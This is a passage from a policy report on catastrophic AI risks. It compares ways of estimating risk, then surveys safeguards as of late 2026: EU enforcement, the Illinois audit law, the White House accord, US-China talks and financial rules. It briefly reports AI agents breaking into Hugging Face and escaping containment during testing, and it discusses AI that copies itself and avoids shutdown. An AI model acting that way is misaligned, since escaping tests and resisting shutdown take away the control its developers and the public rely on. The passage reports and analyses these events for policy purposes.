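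In the project with 22 people, neither side moved much towards the other after long discussion. Much of their dispute was apparently about timing, because they were closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

### Chin's seven dimensions

A different approach is to describe risks without putting numbers on them. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six risks along seven dimensions:

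- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm.
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a simple chain or involves feedback.
- **Reach:** whether it stays with those involved or spills over to others.
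- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

Chin pairs each answer with suitable countermeasures. If harm is intentional, for example, companies can check who their customers are. This is a good way to find safeguards that work against several risks, but it doesn't help much with ranking the risks, because no dimension measures the size of the harm, its speed or whether people could reverse it. Chin's six risks also leave out surveillance and have no separate entry for an economic crash.

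Chin seems wrong to class chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having "internalized" reach, which he defines as consequences that mostly stay with the people or organisations directly involved in the activity. When someone uses AI to make a pathogen, those involved are the attacker, the model's developer and perhaps a supplier of materials, but nearly everyone who would die is outside that group. Their deaths would be a clear example of what economists call an externality, a harm to outsiders.

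Perhaps Chin counted the victims as involved because the attacker aims at them. That reasoning could barely hold for a chemical attack on a single building, and it fails for a disease that spreads to other continents or fallout that drifts across a border. He also calls these weapons "linear", which may describe the path from model to release but not the contagion that follows, which is a feedback loop.

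For harms that spill over, Chin recommends impact assessments, attention to externalities and rules that change incentives, but he adds nothing special for internalised harms. Because of this mistake, a regulator who followed the scheme literally would skip those measures for the weapons that could kill the most outsiders.

### Scenarios priced by underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can give a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who rely on past losses ignore the last two groups.

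Their proposal is a repeated three-step process. One team writes detailed stories of how a catastrophe could happen, including what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Lloyd's blackout scenario is a similar exercise.

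The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, which arrive at random at some average rate, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose catastrophes arrive at a rate of 2% a year and cost $50 billion on average. The expected loss over ten years is $10 billion. But that average could mean that every catastrophe costs exactly $50 billion, or that 90% of them cost $10 billion and 10% cost $410 billion. In the first case no single event ever passes $100 billion. In the second, there is about a 2% chance per decade of one that does. A government that saw only the average would miss the difference, which is why Carpenter and colleagues want the whole distribution.

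Separating the writers from the underwriters is probably the best part of the idea, because people who have spent a month on a frightening story are bad judges of how likely it is. Detail can also reduce alarm, because it gives the underwriters specific steps to question, which a vague fear of "AI takeover" does not.

However, the underwriters would have no more data than anyone else about an AI catastrophe, so their figures would still be guesses. The simple model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one crisis can set off another. The model works best for harms that have a price. Underwriters could make a reasonable estimate of the loss from a cyberattack or a market crash, but it isn't clear what figure they should enter for a country that loses its freedom. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

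### Do the numbers mean anything?

Nobody has a track record of predicting global catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90% under the first forecast and 99% under the second, so the decade would hardly help to decide between them. Even if the first forecast were right, it would take about 230 years to have a 90% chance of seeing a catastrophe.

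The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually rely on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have neither for human extinction from AI, so in this view the percentages are opinions that look like measurements. A superforecaster's good record on elections doesn't show skill at forecasting events this rare.

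This criticism seems mostly right about the exact figures. A difference between 2% and 4% by 2100 means very little. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, and a government that refuses to estimate a risk will in practice assume some size for it anyway, often zero. Forecasts for the next few years are also easier to check. The trial with 153 novices checked one, and the median forecaster had overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. That supports the sceptics, but it also shows that people can test part of the argument. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for similarly testable questions, such as whether testers would find an AI system before 2030 that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Answering even the best of these questions would probably have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

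In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will change society slowly. Inventing a method is faster than building useful products with it, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect societies to have decades to adapt, as they did with earlier technologies.

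The argument that slow adoption limits harm is strongest for the economic channel. If firms take 30 years to automate, workers have much more time to retrain or retire, and the small job losses so far are consistent with slow automation. The argument is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face either, since the agents that broke into it were still in a test. Slow institutions can even increase the risk, because a water utility that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to replace the controllers that an attacker can already reach.

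Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to be certain. They recommend policies that make societies more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, partly because such policies would still help if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they expect.

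## Which channels current safeguards cover

Governments can protect people from a danger without agreeing on how likely it is, but someone has to be responsible for doing so. The experts in MIT's survey put most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. In aviation and medicine, too, the people most at risk are not the ones most responsible for safety, but laws, inspectors and lawsuits force manufacturers to protect passengers and patients. AI has few such rules so far, and most of them cover only some of the channels.

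### The risks that developers test for

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they add when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" rating comes from its framework. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

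The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

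Both lists include engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, and both omit war, state surveillance and economic crashes. The code also tells companies to look for other risks, such as those to economic security and democracy, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. Harmful manipulation comes closest to the missing channels because it could include propaganda or misleading a leader in a crisis, but it doesn't include mass surveillance by the police.

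The AI Act doesn't cover the risks of an investment boom because its definition of systemic risk includes only risks specific to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. This is a reasonable limit for a law about AI products, provided that other rules cover the remaining risks.

| Channel | Who should prevent it | Who should stop it | Who leads recovery | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
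| Engineered pathogens | AI developers, DNA suppliers, laboratories | Health services | Health ministries | AI Act, 1972 weapons treaty, DNA screening policies |
| Cyberattacks | AI developers, software makers, infrastructure operators | Operators and national cyber agencies | Operators | AI Act, security rules for infrastructure |
| Accidents and loss of control | AI developers and firms that use their models | The same companies | Nobody in particular | AI Act, some US state laws |
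| War | National leaders and armies | Leaders, through diplomacy | Surviving governments and aid agencies | Laws of war, arms treaties |
| Surveillance | Legislatures and courts | Courts and voters | Later governments | AI Act's bans, constitutions, privacy laws |
| Economic crash | Financial regulators | Central banks and exchanges | Finance ministries | Banking and trading rules |

Some current safeguards come with little power to enforce them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors. Governments have to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the organisation can't force a government to report an outbreak.

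### EU enforcement since August

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €50 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

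The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that by early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and said it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January.

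The case could show how far the Act covers accidents during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an EU official says that the Commission won't apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but will if the model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law applies only after containment fails. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during research. The companies may well contest both arguments, so the EU's coverage of loss of control is least certain during testing, when the worst known incidents happened.

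### The Illinois audit law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, so some states have written their own. Illinois's law requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it in July. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Developers may support such a law because it also binds competitors who might otherwise save money by skipping audits.

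According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 million in property damage. California's similar law sets the damage threshold at $1 billion, so the $1 million figure may be a mistake. The phrase "single incident" fits an attack or an accident, but ten years of falling wages or growing surveillance would be hard to describe as one incident.

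As of December 2026 the law had not been overturned, and no lawsuit against it seems to be public. But in December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

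Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for cases where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but their 56 Senate seats will be short of the 60 votes most bills need there.

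### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

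The accord mainly covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems without permission. Developers already test for most of these risks, so the accord could improve those tests but does little about the channels that current safeguards miss. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common test method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to some extent, its test method.

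On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January as well. The deadlines make a broken promise easy to spot, but the government has no penalty for breaking one.

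In June Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due around the start of February.

### Armies and the US–China dialogue

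The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Armies still have to obey the laws of war, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States never ratified, requires its members to check that any new weapon is lawful. Reviewers consider, for example, whether a weapon can be aimed at soldiers without hitting civilians indiscriminately. But two weapons that each pass review could still escalate a skirmish by reacting to each other.

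The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was due by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but by early December there seemed to be no public report of it taking place.

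Trump and Xi met in China in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because it is limited to "major" operations, it also might not cover an air defence battery shooting down one aircraft, although that could be enough to start a war.

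The incident channel needs more work before it can help. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for alerting each other. Neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies also can't report an incident until they know what their agents have done, and OpenAI was slow to find out about the Hugging Face attack.

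### Police cameras and financial markets

The AI Act restricts some surveillance. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even in these cases, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

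Companies that break one of the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But each member state decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies, and national authorities do much of the enforcement. These rules can restrain a police force in a country with independent courts, but they would be much weaker against a government that had taken over the courts, and they don't apply in Xinjiang.

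The code doesn't include economic crashes, but financial regulators have strong powers that apply whether or not AI was involved. Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Since 2025, EU regulators have also been able to oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on, which could help if one supplier's AI model became a shared weakness.

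Hedge funds and the companies that build data centres face lighter rules than banks. Financial regulators also have no power to deal with mass unemployment. That is the responsibility of parliaments, which can change taxes and benefits but seldom do so quickly.

### What testing a single model misses

Testing a model before release works best when the danger comes from what the model can do and one company controls access to it. If testers find that a model gives good advice on making pathogens, the developer can block those answers or delay the release. Testers can also find many faults before customers depend on the model. But this testing can't prevent accidents that happen during the tests, such as the Hugging Face attack.

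Structural harms can occur even when every model passes its own tests. Suppose that 100 funds each use a trading model that sells $1 billion of shares after prices fall 5%, and that each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.05%. Anyone who tests one model will see a sensible precaution that barely affects the market. If all 100 funds sell together, prices fall by another 5%, which may set off more selling. Similarly, a military system that responds to an attack within a minute may work as intended and be dangerous only because the other side has one too.

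Regulators can look for problems that arise between organisations by testing many of them together. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them, which no firm could have discovered by testing its own systems. Regulators could similarly ask banks, hospitals and power companies what they would do if a widely used AI model failed.

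Other structural harms come from the pressure to compete. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the full cost, even though its rivals share the benefit. MIT's researchers therefore suggest competition policy and labour protections alongside technical safeguards.

### The case for general resilience

Some preparations help regardless of what caused the disaster. A hospital with enough generator fuel can keep working if a cyberattack, a storm or a faulty AI update cuts its power. Testing and isolation slow an epidemic whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory leak or a terrorist.

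Backups that cover several channels are especially useful when nobody knows which channel is the most dangerous. If six channels each account for a sixth of expected deaths, a safeguard that halves the deaths from one channel reduces the total by about 8%. Backups that prevent only 15% of the deaths in four channels reduce the total by 10%, and the government doesn't have to guess which channel comes first.

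Governments still tend to underinvest in such measures. Stauffer and colleagues observe that governments usually prepare for events with a known frequency and manageable severity. An official can use records of past floods to justify a flood budget, but has no similar record for an AI catastrophe. Resilience may be easier to fund because generators and laboratories are also useful in ordinary emergencies.

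The world's grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, and China holds a large share of them. These stocks could get many countries through a long blackout or one bad harvest if governments shared them. After the largest nuclear war, harvests would fail for years, so the stocks would mainly give people time to find other food.

Crisis hotlines are inexpensive, but they work only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

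Critics can fairly object that these measures do little against permanent repression or loss of control. Food reserves and reliable power stations would serve a dictatorship as well as a democracy, and might even help the dictatorship survive. People who want to resist repression need independent courts, a free press, and soldiers willing to refuse orders, and stockpiling can't provide these.

For loss of control, the objection is strong once AI systems can defeat every attempt to stop them, because they could presumably disable the backups too. It is weaker before that point. If a water utility's staff practise running the pumps by hand, they can switch off a misbehaving AI system without cutting off the water. Officials who know this will probably order a shutdown sooner, while it can still work.
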